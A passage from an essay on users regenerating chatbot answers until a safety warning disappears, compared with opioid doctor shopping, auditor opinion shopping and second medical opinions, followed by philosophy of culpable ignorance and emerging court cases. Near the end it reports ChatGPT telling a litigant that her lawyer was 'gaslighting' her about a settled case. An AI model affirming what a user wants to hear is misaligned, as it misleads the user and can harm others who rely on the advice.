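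The best-known national estimate does not use a fixed threshold. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers"*, analysed 146.1 million prescriptions for opioid painkillers that US pharmacies dispensed in 2008. They took everyone who bought opioids in January or February and counted how many different prescribers each used over the next ten months.

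If these patients had formed a single population, in which people found new prescribers at random and at similar rates, about 19,000 of them would have used more than five. The real number was 359,000. McDonald and Carlson therefore modelled the patients as a mixture of groups. The probability that a patient uses *n* prescribers is then

P(n) = Σ_k π_k × λ_k^n × e^(−λ_k) / n!

where π_k is the share of patients in group *k* and λ_k is that group's average number of prescribers. Three groups fit the data well. Most patients belonged to a group that averaged less than one prescriber over the ten months. An extreme group, an estimated 0.7% of all purchasers, averaged 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers over the year and bought 4% of all opioids by weight. Adults in this group who sometimes paid cash, which can help a buyer avoid detection, used about twice as many prescribers as those who always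 used insurance.

McDonald and Carlson presume that the extreme group were doctor shoppers, but they didn't have patients' diagnoses and caution that they could be certain about very few individuals. They also explain that a fixed threshold misclassifies people because a patient who sees a new doctor on December 30 has one more prescriber for the year than one who does so on January 2. In their model, such errors were numerous and didn't cancel out. Earlier estimates of the share of opioid patients who were doctor shopping ranged from 0.3% to 12.8%, depending on the place and the definition.

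Counting how often someone regenerates a chatbot's answer has the same weakness. Many people who repeat a question aren't shopping for a preferred answer, and someone who is may get it on the second try.

Doctor shoppers may also rely on one doctor more than the name suggests. In *Opioid prescription patterns among patients who doctor shop*, Schneberk, Raffetto and colleagues (2020) found that 1.3% of about 3 million Californian opioid patients met the six-prescriber definition of doctor shopping at some point in eight years. These patients met it for only about a third of the time they were taking opioids, and they got more than half of their supply from one main prescriber. Doctors who saw them briefly supplied 2% to 5%.

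### What prescription databases achieved

Doctor shopping for drugs works because each doctor sees only part of what the patient is doing. Many governments have responded with prescription monitoring programmes, databases that record who prescribed and dispensed high-risk medicines, and to whom. A doctor or pharmacist can check the patient's history before prescribing or dispensing more.

*Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation* (Picco, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied the prescription monitoring database in the Australian state of Victoria. When a doctor there starts to write a prescription for a monitored medicine, the clinic's software shows a notification if the patient's record needs review. The notification is red if the patient has had a high dose, a dangerous combination of drugs, or prescriptions from four or more prescribers in the past 90 days. Doctors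 could use the system from April 2019 and had to use it from April 2020.

The researchers tracked how many patients had four or more prescribers in 90 days, using records from 562 general practices. They compared monitored medicines with others, such as antidepressants, that the database did not cover. When the voluntary system began, the rate for monitored medicines fell by 3.55 patients per 1,000 relative to the others, or 15.4% below the level expected without it. The rate kept falling for a year. It did not drop further when the system became mandatory, and a slight upward trend followed.

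The pandemic makes that second result hard to interpret. The rate for unmonitored medicines jumped in April 2020, which suggests that something other than the database was changing how people saw doctors. It is also unclear whether the study measured doctor shopping, because 96% of the episodes took place within a single clinic, and many of these patients may have seen whichever doctor was free. However, the records covered only about 55% of practices in the regions studied, so they would have missed some patients who moved between clinics.

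Prescription databases work less well where they have gaps. Kruse and colleagues found that US states did not always share data and that checking was often optional. Some shoppers travelled hundreds of miles to reach a prescriber who didn't check.

Monitoring can also harm patients. Langford and Chiu (2025), in *Opioid deprescribing*, report that it can reduce opioid-related harm but can strain trust between patients and doctors and leave pain undertreated. Some research has linked monitoring to more heroin overdoses. Schneberk and colleagues warn that patients may turn to more dangerous sources if doctors refuse them. In Victoria, deaths from monitored medicines fell after the monitoring database was introduced, but doctors started more patients on medicines it didn't yet track.

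Answer shoppers can get around limits even more easily than doctor shoppers can. If one chatbot limited repeated questions about stopping a drug, a user could open another in seconds, and the second one might give worse advice.

### Companies that shop for an auditor

A company that sells shares to the public must have an auditor, an outside accounting firm, examine its accounts and give an opinion on whether they are fair. An unfavourable opinion can lower the share price and make it harder for the company to borrow, so managers have a reason to look for an auditor who will agree with them.

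The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these companies, calls this opinion shopping. In 1988 the SEC defined it as a search for an auditor "willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that serves the company's goals, even though that treatment "might frustrate reliable reporting" (quoted in DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018, *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*).

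This is possible because accounts depend on estimates. Suppose a company buys a machine for $10 million. If it expects the machine to last five years, it records a cost of $2 million a year. If it expects ten years, the annual cost is $1 million and the annual profit is $1 million higher. Honest accountants can disagree about how long a machine will last, much as lawyers can disagree about an ambiguous lease. A manager who wants the higher profit can look for an accountant who expects ten years.

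DeFond and colleagues studied 1,809 changes of auditor between 2004 and 2015. In the three years before switching auditors, companies made a discretionary change to an estimate that raised their profits in about 2% of company-years. In the three years after, that rate more than doubled. Estimate changes that lowered profits, or that outsiders such as courts or tax authorities caused, did not become more common. Companies that raised their profits this way after switching were also more likely to correct overstated earnings later, which suggests that the new estimates were often no better than the old ones.

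The new auditor doesn't have to be dishonest. DeFond and colleagues point out that a new auditor knows less about the business and may miss what its predecessor would have questioned. Similarly, a chatbot that regenerates an answer has no access to the warning it gave a moment earlier.

### Finding the opinion a company avoided

Early American studies concluded that opinion shopping was futile, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no better than the old auditors' last ones. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, argued that the studies should instead have compared the opinion each company received with the one it would have received that year if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditors.

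Suppose a struggling company has a 60% chance of an unfavourable opinion from its current auditor and a 40% chance from a new one. It switches and gets an unfavourable opinion anyway. A comparison of the two auditors' actual opinions would suggest that switching gained nothing, but it cut the risk by a third. Lennox used data on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed them to estimate both chances for each company. He then tested whether companies tended to dismiss an auditor when the difference

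P(unfavourable if they keep the auditor) − P(unfavourable if they switch)

was large. They did, and he estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the US auditor dismissals he studied, from 1996 to 1998. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, when managers would have had a better idea of what the current auditor was going to conclude.

The same comparison would be simpler with a chatbot, because a researcher with access to the same model can ask a shopper's question 100 times, while nobody can rerun an audit with a different auditor. If the question is about a mole and only five replies describe it as harmless, a user who asked once had about a 5% chance of getting that answer.

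A later study by Jong-Hag Choi and colleagues, described in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, looked at how shopping affected the warnings investors received. It covered about 3,560 US companies in financial distress. An auditor who seriously doubts that a company can stay in business is supposed to issue a going-concern opinion. The researchers estimated that 57% of the companies shopped, and that 16% of those received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the rest. Among the 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others.

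The bankruptcies make this stronger evidence than a difference in opinions alone, because they show that these companies were in danger. But the researchers inferred shopping from a statistical model, so they may have misclassified some companies. The 57% is also not comparable with Lennox's 17%, which is a share of dismissals, because a company in Choi's study could shop by keeping a lenient auditor as well as by hiring one.

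### The duty to disclose a change of auditor

An American public company that changes auditors must disclose on a public form whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether the two had a disagreement or the auditor gave an unfavourable opinion in the previous two years. The company must also disclose whether it consulted the new auditor beforehand. The SEC then asks the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. When Lennox wrote, British companies did not even have to notify the London Stock Exchange of a change.

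The former auditor's letter is a useful check because it lets the adviser the company rejected contradict the company's account. DeFond and colleagues note that there is no similar check on the disclosure about consulting the new auditor, since the company and the new auditor may both prefer to keep quiet. Managers can also study an auditor's record with other clients instead of asking a question they would have to report.

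Disclosure makes shopping riskier but hasn't stopped it. Lennox cites research showing that share prices fell when companies reported a disagreement with a departing auditor. He also found that audit committees, the directors who oversee the accounts, were less likely to approve dismissals that looked like shopping. Independent members of committees that disapproved were more likely to leave. According to CFO, shopping by distressed companies fell sharply in 2004–2006, after Congress tightened the rules on auditing, and then returned to its earlier level.

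The friend who receives a screenshot of the "safe" answer has less protection than an investor, because the woman who sent it doesn't have to disclose the three warnings she got first, and no rejected adviser will write to correct her.

### Chatbots, doctors and auditors compared

| | Chatbot | Doctor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another try | Seconds, often free | An appointment and perhaps a fee | A new contract and months of work |
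| Independence | Regenerated answers come from one model | Different people with similar training | Different firms, but the client pays each one |
| Memory of earlier tries | None after regenerating | Only what the patient or the records reveal | The public filing |
| Records | The user's history and the provider's logs | Medical files, and a database for some drugs | A public form and the former auditor's letter |
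| Power to refuse | The user can regenerate a refusal | Can decline to prescribe | Can withhold a clean opinion or resign |
| What the shopper gets | Text | A diagnosis or prescription | A signed opinion that investors rely on |

The most important difference is probably the time and effort involved. The extreme patients in McDonald and Carlson's data used 10 prescribers in a year. Users can regenerate an answer 10 times in a few minutes, before they have second thoughts or a worried relative intervenes. Regenerating is also easy enough to be worthwhile for small questions that nobody would take to two doctors.

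Doctors' opinions are more independent of one another than a chatbot's regenerated answers, because doctors differ in training and experience while the regenerated answers share one model's errors. A patient who ignores warnings from nine doctors therefore discards more evidence than a user who ignores nine warnings from one chatbot. But the tenth doctor may have noticed something the others missed, whereas a chatbot's tenth answer usually differs only by chance.

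A doctor or auditor who refuses has taken a position and may have to defend it. PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, left a public record when it resigned as auditor of the technology company SonicWall in 2005 after they disagreed over an estimate for returned sales. A user can replace a chatbot's refusal with another try, and the only record may be in logs that no doctor can consult. Perrone (2026) notes in *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* that the US law protecting medical records doesn't apply to companies that make chatbots.

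The comparison with opioid prescriptions is weakest when it comes to what the shopper obtains. A prescription gets the patient the drug even if the symptoms are invented. In that respect, an opioid shopper is more like an attacker who resamples a chatbot for instructions that work. An answer that a mole is harmless helps the woman only if it is true, and it doesn't oblige anyone else to act.

Opinion shopping falls somewhere in between. A clean audit opinion can help a company borrow money even if its accounts are wrong, because lenders believe it. A tenant who sends his landlord a favourable chatbot answer may hope for a similar effect, but the landlord can ask a chatbot too.

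### How often a second opinion changes the first

Patients have good reasons to consult another doctor, and many doctors encourage it. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) defines a second opinion as independent guidance from another physician in the same specialty, often sought by a patient who intends to return to the first.

Second opinions often change or clarify the first. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies. In those that compared diagnoses, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. Most of the remaining cases involved some clarification. Jahanzeb's review of cancer care cites changes in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cases. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (2020) cites earlier studies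 in that field that found new diagnoses in only about 10% of cases.

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, reported a much higher figure in 2017. Its researchers compared the original and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred there. The diagnosis stayed the same for 12% of patients, became more precise for 66%, and changed completely for 21%. Clinicians tend to refer patients they can't diagnose, so these cases were probably harder than average, and the figures don't apply to everyone who wants another opinion.

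A second opinion that differs from the first isn't always better. In one study that Jahanzeb describes, urologists recommended surgery to 71% of prostate cancer patients at the first opinion and 91% at the second, including some with low-risk disease. The second doctor also may not be fully independent. In interviews, Dutch cancer specialists admitted they avoided mentioning minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor.

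Patients may also favour a second opinion for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Greenfield and colleagues cite an Israeli survey in which 91% of people who had sought a second opinion preferred it to the first. Some may have preferred it because it was right, and others because the second doctor was kinder or the news was better.

### When doctors dismiss a patient

Some patients see many doctors because the first ones were wrong. Siu (2014), in *Seeing a doctor is just like having a date*, interviewed 30 people in Hong Kong with overactive bladder, which causes frequent and urgent urination. All had gone from one primary care doctor to another for two to five years before getting the correct diagnosis. One man described doctors who suspected a sexually transmitted disease, thought he had emotional problems or accused him of making trouble.

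People with rare diseases often see many doctors in search of a diagnosis. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 people in Europe who had a rare disease or a close relative with one. In 73% of cases, doctors had misdiagnosed the patient or failed to take the symptoms seriously at least once, and 22% of patients had consulted eight or more health professionals. Diagnosis took 4.7 years on average, although half of the patients had one within about nine months. In *Patient- and Caregiver-Reported Experiences of Rare Diseases in Türkiye* (2026), 14.6% of patients diagnosed after symptoms began had seen more than ten physicians first. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (2026), patients had seen an average of 7.3 professionals.

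Being dismissed by one doctor can make patients less willing to believe the next. For *'I still can't forget those words'* (2025), Sloan, Bosley and colleagues surveyed people with autoimmune diseases such as lupus. Of the 347 who reported that a doctor had wrongly blamed their symptoms on their mental health, 55% felt a long-term distrust of doctors. Some found a doctor they trusted only after many attempts. A patient with this history may have good reason to doubt a chatbot that attributes her pain to stress.

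These surveys show that continuing to see doctors sometimes leads to a diagnosis, but not how often. The people surveyed eventually had, or reported having, a diagnosis, so the surveys would have missed those who saw ten doctors about a disease they didn't have. They do show that a rule based only on the number of doctors seen would treat many sick people as doctor shoppers.

### A test for shopping

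Hoping for a different answer isn't enough to turn a second opinion into shopping, though motive seems the natural way to separate the two. Lennox, for example, quotes two accounting researchers who complain that managers seeking another opinion don't always have "a desire to be right". At one neurology clinic in Greenfield and colleagues' review, 59% of patients seeking a second opinion hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment. A man who has just learned that he has an incurable disease will naturally hope that the next doctor disagrees, but he is still seeking a second opinion if he would take a confirmation seriously.

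It is more practical to look at what the person does:

- Did they decide beforehand how many times to ask?
- Do all the answers count?
- Do the answers come from independent sources?

Counting all the answers matters most. As the drug example showed, someone who weighs every answer properly can stop at any point without being misled. Deciding beforehand how many times to ask mainly protects against self-deception, because it is easy to find fault with an unwelcome answer and decide that one more try would be fair. The more independent the answers are, the more a user can learn from asking again.

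The woman who regenerates until a chatbot calls her mole harmless fails on all three counts. The man who asks one chatbot about his medicines three times and compares the replies passes the first two. He is being honest with himself, but he has mostly learned how consistent the chatbot's answers are, and a pharmacist would give him a better second opinion.

Robert Wachter, a physician and medical technology expert at the University of California, San Francisco, told Perrone that he sometimes gives the same information to ChatGPT and Gemini and feels "a little bit more secure" when they agree. He is checking whether two sources match, which isn't shopping as long as he also takes disagreement seriously.

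His caution seems about right. In the drug example, a chatbot's answer was right 74% of the time, and the chances that stopping was safe started out even. If two such chatbots made their mistakes independently and both answered "safe", the chance that stopping was safe would be

0.74² / (0.74² + 0.26²) = 89%

Two "safe" answers from the same chatbot would raise the chance only to 79%. Since different chatbots share some errors, the true value for a pair like Wachter's would probably lie between the two figures. If one answered "safe" and the other "unsafe", the chance would return to 50%, and it would be more sensible to ask a pharmacist than to look for a third chatbot to break the tie in favour of stopping.

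Patients whom doctors have dismissed usually can't decide beforehand how many opinions they will need. They can still pass the rest of the test if they tell each new doctor what the others concluded and why. They also often have new evidence, because a symptom that has lasted another six months or a treatment that has failed may rule out an earlier explanation. If they use a chatbot, they would do better to add these facts to the question and take the possible diagnoses to a doctor who can test for them than to regenerate the answer until it names a disease.

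## Who is morally responsible for the answer the user picked?

A user who knows that a chatbot's answers vary, and who regenerates a response until its warning disappears, is responsible for acting on the answer they keep. The provider can also be responsible for the same harm, because it supplied the answer and could foresee that some users would pick it. Blaming one doesn't automatically excuse the other. Responsibility here means being open to blame, which is separate from having to pay damages.

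### Choosing the advice

The woman with the mole read several replies telling her to see a doctor and one calling the mole harmless. The chatbot supplied all of them, but she acted on the reassuring one because she preferred it. That is the main reason to say the decision to skip the doctor was hers.

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre made a similar point, that to choose an adviser is "to commit oneself by that choice." During the Second World War, a student asked him whether to join the Free French forces in England or stay with his mother, who had already lost one son and lived only for him. Sartre thought no moral theory or adviser could settle this. Some priests supported the Resistance and others collaborated with the Germans, so a student who chose which priest to ask would already have chosen the advice.

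An answer shopper goes further than the student because she reads the advice before she selects it, while he had to guess what a priest would tell him.

Sartre also describes a Jesuit he met in prison. The man had grown up poor, failed in love and failed a military exam, and he took all this as a sign that God meant him for a religious life. Sartre held him entirely responsible for this interpretation, because he could equally have concluded that he should become a carpenter. The friend described on Hacker News likewise decided for himself what ChatGPT's warnings meant.

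Sartre's student faced a question with no correct answer, but whether a mole is dangerous does have one. The comparison fits better when a medical decision depends on values, such as whether a longer life is worth more side effects. A patient who picks the rarer recommendation in such a case has mostly expressed her own priorities, and telling her family that the chatbot decided would be misleading.

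### What the user may not know

Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it (*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John seems not to be to blame unless he should have known what the button did.

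A chatbot user can misunderstand a "Try again" button. Someone used to reloading faulty web pages may assume that the first answer was an error and the second is the correction. He thinks he has been given the right answer, not that he is choosing between two, especially if the first has disappeared from the screen.

The encyclopedia lists four things a person might need to be aware of to be morally responsible: the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. A user who has read a warning to see a doctor usually knows the alternative, and probably the possible consequences too. Some philosophers require a person to have foreseen the specific kind of harm that followed, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. A user who has read a reply that mentions skin cancer meets even the stricter requirement. But she may not understand that regenerating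 gives her another answer from the same model, not a better-informed one.

Many people ask health questions while they are in pain or panicking, so they may have less control over which answer they pick than if they were calmly comparing replies. Fear seldom removes control altogether, though a compulsion to ask again, as in OCD, may come close. People also look harder for faults in bad news, so many users who regenerate answers probably feel that they are rejecting an unwelcome answer because it is poor.

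### When ignorance is no excuse

Suppose a man starts taking a sedating medicine and asks a chatbot whether he can drive. It tells him not to, and he regenerates the answer until, on the seventh try, it tells him he can drive if he feels alert. He now sincerely believes that driving is safe, sets off for work and injures a cyclist. He didn't know that driving was unsafe, but he contributed to his own ignorance by regenerating the answer.

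In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier step a benighting act. She asked whether someone who is to blame for a benighting act is also to blame for the wrong he later does unwittingly. Conservatives treat culpable ignorance as no excuse, moderates as a partial excuse and liberals as a full one. A liberal would blame the driver for regenerating the warnings but not for hitting the cyclist. Smith now believes there is no argument for the conservative or moderate position. On her account, a person is to blame for a wrong act only if the act itself came from objectionable desires, and by the time the driver set off he wanted only to get to work safely.

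*In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich, 2023) defends the middle position with the case of Anne, a lifeguard. She leaves her training for ten minutes to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important, and misses the lesson on resuscitating infants. Later a baby dies because she uses the adult procedure. Anne had no bad motive during the rescue, but Goodrich argues that doing wrong is enough to make someone culpable unless an excuse blocks it. He argues that the strength of Anne's excuse needn't depend only on the moment of the rescue.

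The driver seems to have a weaker excuse than Anne. She never heard the lesson she needed, but he had read his six times.

Philosophers who call themselves volitionists would still excuse many people like him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their argument to Michael Zimmerman, who published it in 1997:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant.
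2. People can't decide at will what to believe, so he is to blame for his ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier act for which he is to blame.
3. He is to blame for that act only if he knew at the time that it was wrong. If he didn't, the search moves back to a still earlier act.

The search for blame can end only with someone who does what he consciously believes he shouldn't do, all things considered. The driver would be to blame only if he had thought "I shouldn't be doing this" at some point and carried on anyway. Many users who regenerate answers probably think something milder, such as "that one was overcautious", so by this argument they wouldn't be to blame.

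Most philosophers consider this conclusion too lenient, but they disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person can be to blame if he merely realises that his action might be wrong, because people should hold back when they are unsure whether they will cause harm. This seems the best reply for answer shopping, because a user who has just read six warnings can hardly claim he never considered the danger, even if he thinks the warnings exaggerate it.

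William FitzPatrick accepts that people can be to blame even if they never suspected they were doing wrong. His example is Mr. Potter, a businessman who believes his ruthless methods are permissible. FitzPatrick thinks people are to blame for such ignorance when it comes from vices like overconfidence, dogmatism and self-indulgence, and they had the ability and opportunity to learn better. Neil Levy objects that someone who doesn't see his own dismissiveness as a vice has no reason, from his own point of view, to correct it. The Hacker News friend might be such a person. He had an explanation for every warning, so another would have given him no new reason to doubt himself.

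James Montmarquet thinks people have some direct control over their beliefs, because they can control how carefully they form them. Zimmerman disagrees. The driver's case doesn't depend on who is right, because he could have chosen not to press the button however much control he had over his belief.

Some ignorance is also deliberate. Wieland (2016), in *Willful Ignorance*, proposes that a person is wilfully ignorant of a fact if the fact implies that someone is acting wrongly, and the person should and could have considered it but didn't because it was inconvenient. The driver did consider the danger of driving, at least while he was reading the warnings, so the description better fits his ignorance of how often the chatbot advised against driving, which was nearly always. He could have counted the answers in a few seconds but didn't because it suited him not to know.

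The driver may be to blame for driving even if he is not to blame for his ignorance. *Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance* (Yates, 2025) discusses cases in which someone could foresee the later wrong but not the ignorance that led to it. The driver might not have foreseen that an answer would convince him, but he could easily have foreseen that he would end up driving if he kept regenerating.

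### What the provider contributes

The provider built the regenerate button and allowed the answers to vary. It also presented the seventh answer as a complete reply, without showing that the other six had disagreed. It could have foreseen that users would regenerate answers they disliked, since a 2023 study of the companion app Chai already assumed that people regenerate replies because they are dissatisfied with them. No company could have predicted this particular accident, but blame is usually thought to require only that a harm was reasonably foreseeable. A company whose chatbot answers health questions for hundreds of millions of people can expect some of them to regenerate a warning about driving.

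In the provider's defence, chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and adults are entitled to decide which advice to follow. People don't usually blame a library when a reader borrows ten books about a diet and believes the only one that recommends it. Regenerating also has many harmless uses.

However, a reader can see that the ten books have ten different authors, while ten regenerated answers all appear under one name. A general notice about mistakes also applies to both the warnings and the all-clear, so it doesn't help a user decide which to distrust. He needs to know how the chatbot usually answers. The driver could work this out from seven replies, but someone who regenerates once and has seen one answer of each kind can't.

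Respect for users' autonomy is therefore a reason to give them this information as well as to leave the choice to them. It gives the provider no defence against the cyclist, who didn't choose anything. The provider can fairly object that it would have to pay to generate more answers to a given question to find out how they are split. That may excuse it from checking a question about recipes, but it is a weaker excuse when the question is about driving on a sedative.

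Rabbis have long debated how to divide a similar duty between the person who asks and the person who answers. The Talmud forbids asking a second sage to permit something the first has prohibited. According to Talmudology's *Avodah Zara 7a ~ Shopping for a Psak*, the Tosafot, a group of medieval commentators, applied this restriction to the second sage. They let the questioner ask anyone he liked, because more questions lead to closer study and the first sage is sometimes mistaken. Rabbi Moses Isserles later allowed a second question as long as the second sage knew about the first ruling.

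A chatbot user can meet Isserles's condition by telling the model about its earlier answer, for example by typing "you told me earlier not to drive". If the user presses the regenerate button instead, the model answers again without seeing its earlier answer. The user chose to press the button, but the provider decided that regenerating would leave that answer out.

### Is a rare answer the system's opinion?

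Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a mole, and it recommends a doctor in nine answers out of ten but calls the mole harmless in the tenth. Every sentence of the tenth answer may be defensible, since most moles are harmless and the one she describes may have no alarming features. Yet if that answer sounds certain, it gives a false impression, because the system usually recommends a doctor.

When a chatbot changes its answer after a click, usually only the random draw has changed. A doctor who behaved like this would be failing in her job. Suppose she thinks a mole probably needs examining, but she rolls a ten-sided die before she speaks and calls the mole harmless whenever she rolls a ten. Some patients would then hear a confident statement that wasn't her opinion. A professional owes the patient one considered judgement, including any serious doubts, and if she changes her mind, she should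 be able to explain why.

Researchers often treat how frequently a model repeats an answer as a measure of its confidence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 tries. A researcher would infer that the model is about 95% confident in that answer. By that measure, the chatbot is only 10% confident that the mole is harmless.

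Keeling and Street doubt this inference, partly because the split depends on settings, such as temperature, that are unrelated to what the model has learned. Another common setting limits sampling to the most likely tokens, keeping only as many as it takes for their combined probability to pass a chosen threshold. If that threshold were 80%, a model that would otherwise answer "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time would never answer "yes". Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 without this limit distorts the split least. Even then, they find no positive reason to believe that the split reveals the model's confidence, if a model has any.

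*Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes a measure that doesn't require repeated answers. It asks the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

confidence in *p* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The formula avoids the randomness of the draw, but Keeling and Street object to measures of this kind too. It leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question, and its result can change when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning.

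There is also disagreement about who or what would hold the opinion. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation, not to the underlying model, and that this entity has what he calls quasi-beliefs. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, likewise argue against dismissing the characters in such conversations as projections of the user's mind. If each regenerated answer begins a new branch of the conversation, it may belong to a new entity. The tenth answer could then be that entity's sincere view, and the user would resemble someone who visits ten nearly identical advisers and chooses the one who disagrees with the rest.

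Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compares the model to a scriptwriter who predicts what an AI assistant would say. A scriptwriter may be unsure whether a detective will accuse the butler, and still write the accusation so that the detective sounds completely certain. Similarly, a model's answers can vary even though the assistant it portrays always sounds sure. On this view, neither the nine warnings nor the single all-clear has to be the model's own opinion.

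The moral complaint doesn't depend on whether a machine can believe anything. A provider offers each reply as its product's answer, and users reasonably take a confident reply to be the product's usual answer. If the usual answer is different, the reply misleads them. A rare answer presented this way is like a judge's dissent labelled as the court's ruling. Courts avoid this problem by publishing dissents as dissents.

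A rare answer can still be true, and it does not always mislead. A tenant who asks for the best argument that he can break an ambiguous lease, for example, gets what he requested.

### Is blame a fixed sum?

Zimmerman argued in a 1985 paper that a person's responsibility for an outcome doesn't shrink just because somebody else is responsible too. On this view, blaming the user more doesn't by itself mean blaming the provider less, though people often talk as if it does.

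Suppose a pharmacist puts the wrong label on a bottle and a nurse gives out the tablets without the usual check. The patient falls ill. If it turns out that the nurse was drunk, she deserves more blame than anyone had thought, but the pharmacist's mistake is as bad as it was before.

Each of them caused only part of the harm, because it took both errors to make the patient ill. The same is true of the driver and the provider. The driver needed a permissive answer to be somewhere among the replies, and he saw it only because he persisted. Perhaps each is less responsible than someone who causes an accident alone. But any reduction comes from the need for a second cause, whether or not anyone is to blame for that cause. The pharmacist's part would have been just as small if a computer failure had prevented the check.

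The provider and the user can each become more or less responsible without blame passing from one to the other. If the provider put a clear notice beside the button explaining that a new answer is another draw and not a correction, it would be less responsible because it had taken more care, and its users would be more responsible because they knew more. If the provider did nothing after learning from its records that people were regenerating warnings about driving, it would be more to blame, but the driver would be no less so. Both sides can also be nearly blameless, for example when a confused user gets bad advice from a small charity that had no means of testing its chatbot.

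Compensation differs from blame because the cyclist's losses come to a definite amount, and whatever one party pays reduces what the other owes. A court may therefore have to split that amount between them, even when blame can't be split this way.

### Four users

An elderly man who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether he can add ibuprofen for his back. It warns him about bleeding. He assumes it has misread the name of his medicine and presses "Try again". This time it says an occasional tablet is fine, so he takes one. He doesn't know that both answers came from the same model and the same prompt. His position is close to John's with the light switch, and the provider deserves most of the criticism because it gave dangerous advice and let it pass for a correction. But he was somewhat careless too, since two opposite answers about bleeding are a good reason to ring a pharmacist, even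 for someone who knows nothing about language models.

Fear matters more in the second case. A woman finds a lump in her breast late at night, regenerates the chatbot's advice until it describes a harmless cyst, and puts off seeing a doctor for two months. She knows she is looking for comfort, but she is terrified and mainly puts herself at risk. Calling this a moral wrong would be harsh, and imprudence seems a better word. Her responsibility also changes over time. At two in the morning she may be in no state to weigh the answers, but she has many calmer days afterwards to make an appointment. The provider can't treat her fear as an unlucky accident, because frightened people are among the most predictable users of a service that answers health questions.

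The driver is the user most clearly to blame, if he knew that answers vary and was counting on it. He had read about the danger and put other people at risk. He would easily be blameworthy by Guerrero's standard, and even by Zimmerman's if he admitted to himself, while regenerating, that he shouldn't be doing it. A liberal of Smith's kind would blame him only for the regenerating, but would still blame him seriously, since he knew then that he was risking other people's safety.

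The driver is guilty, but the provider is also responsible. If one in seven answers permits driving on a sedating medicine, about one in seven people who ask only once will get that answer. They didn't keep asking until they got the answer they wanted, and the provider owes them a better one.

The fourth user is a father whose small daughter has a high fever and is unusually drowsy. The chatbot advises him to take her to hospital, but he regenerates the reply until he gets one that advises giving her fluids and waiting until morning. She bears the risk and has no say in it, so neither he nor the provider can appeal to his right to make his own decisions. He also has a duty to look after her that the driver didn't have towards the cyclist.

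The father's reasons affect how harshly to judge him. Wieland discusses a mother who never asks how her son can afford the expensive gifts he brings her, because she loves him and doesn't want to learn that he deals drugs. The father may likewise be unable to bear the thought that his daughter is seriously ill. He might instead want to get some sleep before an early shift, or to avoid finding out that he should have taken her in yesterday. Wieland's account covers all three motives, since in each case the truth would be inconvenient.

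In *Ethics of ignorance* (2020), Wieland contrasts volitionism with a rival view, attributionism, which holds that people are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. A father who wants an undisturbed night shows too little concern for his daughter, and attributionists would blame him even if he never realised that he ought to find out more. Attributionists might judge the father who can't face her illness more gently, because he cares a great deal. But her safety depended on his acting on the warning, and by regenerating it he put his own peace of mind first. He may also have been right that chatbots send too many people to hospital, but he could then have called a doctor or a nurse, who would have asked how drowsy she was.

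## What have courts said about people who rely on a chatbot's advice?

The cases below involve people who took advice from a chatbot, or from lawyers who approved what their clients wanted to do. None was decided on whether someone regenerated an answer, but they are the closest guidance on how a court might treat someone who does so until they get the answer they want.

American courts have held people responsible for what they file, even when AI wrote it. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) describes a Missouri appeals court that ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal containing cases that AI had made up. In January 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago declined to punish a man suspected of the same thing, but wrote that people without lawyers must still "shoulder responsibility" for the accuracy of their filings.

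Those rulings concern a litigant's duty to the court. They don't settle who pays when a chatbot's advice harms the user or someone else. Two lawsuits filed in 2026 raise that question.

### A settled case and a second adviser

The American insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had earlier sued the insurer over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims. A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and he replied that nobody could reopen the case. According to the complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and ChatGPT answered that she was.

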